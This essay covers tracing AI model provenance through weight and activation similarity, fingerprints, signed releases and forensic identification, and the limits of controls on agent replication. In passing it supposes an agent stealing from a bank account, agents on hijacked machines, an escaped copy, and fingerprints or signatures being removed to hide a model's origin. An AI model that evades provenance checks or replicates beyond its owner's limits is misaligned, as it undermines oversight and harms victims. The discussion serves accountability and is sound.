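A wrong match could ruin a developer's reputation. Bin Adil and Aamir describe how an anonymous group claimed in July 2025 that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's. The group's evidence was a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied that the similarity came from copying. The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

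Some methods compare models' internal activity as they read the same text instead of comparing their weights. One earlier method of this kind treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models were unrelated. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it to 14 models from seven families. All 84 unrelated pairs scored above 0.5, so the method would have wrongly flagged every one as related.

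Part of the problem was statistical, because with the usual small number of test sentences, even two sets of random numbers could score 0.976. A standard correction reduced that score to 0.001 but didn't solve the problem for real models. One Qwen model still scored 0.685 against an unrelated model and only 0.674 against its own chat version. Tang and colleagues think that models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways, so a high score may only show that two developers used much the same data.

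One paper proposes comparing how a model's activity changes from one layer to the next, and reports that this separates related from unrelated models even after fine-tuning, merging and compression. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) aims to make finer distinctions from weights alone, such as whether two models share a base or only belong to the same series. Both papers are recent, and a second method ought to confirm any result before it is used to support an accusation of theft.

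### Fingerprints placed before release

A bank dealing with an agent over the internet has only the agent's messages, so it can't run tests that require the model's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that can link a model's output to a particular developer's model, but the tester needs that model's training data, which few developers publish, and either a lot of output or the means to retrain several models.

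A developer can make a model's descendants easier to trace by training the model, before release, to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Anyone who knows the secret can later put the question to a suspect model and compare the answer. If an unrelated model had an independent 1% chance of giving the right answer to each of five such questions, its chance of getting all five right would be one in ten billion.

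A fingerprint question can become known once somebody uses it, so it helps to have many. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 fingerprints into one Llama model without making it less useful, and the fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning.

Not all fingerprints last that well. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) tested three kinds in three models after further training on a set of chats. One kind disappeared from all three models. Another disappeared from two and had a success rate of 40% in the third. The researchers' own kind still worked every time. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which also tests its own method, reports that its fingerprints survive compression and that most survive fine-tuning. Developers choosing between these methods would benefit from an independent comparison.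 Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that determined modification of a model can defeat some fingerprints.

### Signed releases

Developers who want to be identified can use a signature, which is simpler than a fingerprint. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* describes a lineage as a sequence of agent releases, each signed with its maker's cryptographic key. Users can check that a release came from whoever holds the key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

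A lineage can become the "main" one if it is stable, widely used, independently evaluated and still maintained, and has a record of past incidents. Popularity isn't enough, because people can manipulate downloads and votes. Main status makes a lineage easier to find but gives it no control over its descendants, and each owner decides whether to install its updates. If the maintainers discover a dangerous fault, they can warn the owners of descendants but can't switch those descendants off. In Zhu and Wang's ledger, by contrast, revoking an ancestor stops every descendant from taking protected actions.

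This is a realistic view of open publication, since the maintainers couldn't enforce more control over files on other people's computers. The proposal leaves control over spawning to the owner, who approves a quota in advance. New agents stay in quarantine until somebody activates them. That would prevent accidents, but it wouldn't stop an owner who wanted more copies. The design also comes from a company's position paper and has no working version.

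Signatures help honest developers prove where their models came from. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave out the signature, and then only a test of the model itself could reveal the origin.

### The family, the copy and the person

If an agent running on a rented server empties a customer's bank account and the police seize the server, they may want to know which family the model belongs to, which copy it is, or who was running it.

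| What the police want to know | Where to look | What the answer allows |
|---|---|---|
| The model's family | The weights, or answers to secret questions | Warning other users about a fault in the same model |
| The particular copy | Machine logs, credentials, and the agent's prompt and notes | Finding where it came from and whether it made others |
| The person running it | The host's account, payment and login records | Arrest or a claim for compensation |

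Tests on weights and fingerprints mostly identify the model family. If nobody has altered the weights, the police don't need a statistical test, because a short fingerprint of the file will match the published original. But it will also match every other unaltered download. Weights don't record how often people have copied them, so a first copy and a hundredth are identical, unlike cells, whose shortened telomeres give a rough idea of how often their line has divided.

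Fingerprints can identify a particular copy if the developer gives each recipient a different set. A developer that shares a model privately with 50 companies could then find out whose copy had leaked. This doesn't work for an ordinary public download, where everybody receives the same file.

Finding the person who gave the agent its instructions depends on the records that hosts and services keep. Proving that the model descends from Llama would not identify that person or make Meta responsible for the theft. For most crimes, the payment record for the server would be more useful than the model's ancestry.

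### Whether limits on replication are now futile

Some argue that limits on replication are futile once one capable open model exists, because anyone who wants unlimited copies can use that model, and limits on the others restrict only people who would have behaved well anyway. This is true of the publisher's permission and of spawn limits that the user can remove.

However, many people who run open models don't want unlimited copies. Someone using an open model in OpenClaw has good reason to keep the default limits, which protect against accidents whether or not they stop criminals.

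Copying a model is nearly free, but running it costs money. A person with one suitable processor can run only so many agents at a useful speed, and anyone who needs a thousand processors probably has to rent them. A cloud company can cap how many each customer uses without knowing which model they run or where it came from. This seems the most dependable limit on large populations of open-weight agents, though it doesn't stop people from running agents on hijacked machines at the owners' expense.

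The sites that distribute models also have some power. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes Hugging Face as a potentially influential "chokepoint" for AI policy. The site could require uploaders to declare each model's parent, then check the declaration. Horwitz and colleagues put the number of new models at more than 100,000 a month. At two minutes per model, five computers running modelDNA continuously could scan about that many. But the tool's false-alarm rate would first need to be far better established, since even a low rate could produce thousands of wrong matches a month. The site could also remove a dangerous model, but that wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded, and an escaped copy wouldn't have to upload itself to the site.

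Banks and other services can still refuse an open-weight agent that lacks acceptable credentials, but this has little effect on an agent that does all its work on its owner's computer.

Hardware will become a weaker control as small models improve. If a model of 30 billion parameters comes to match GLM-5.2, as Zhou and Freeman forecast, a version compressed to half a byte per parameter would take about 15 gigabytes and fit on a good home graphics card. Caps at cloud companies would still restrict anyone who wanted thousands of copies, but a person who needed only one or two could avoid the cloud.
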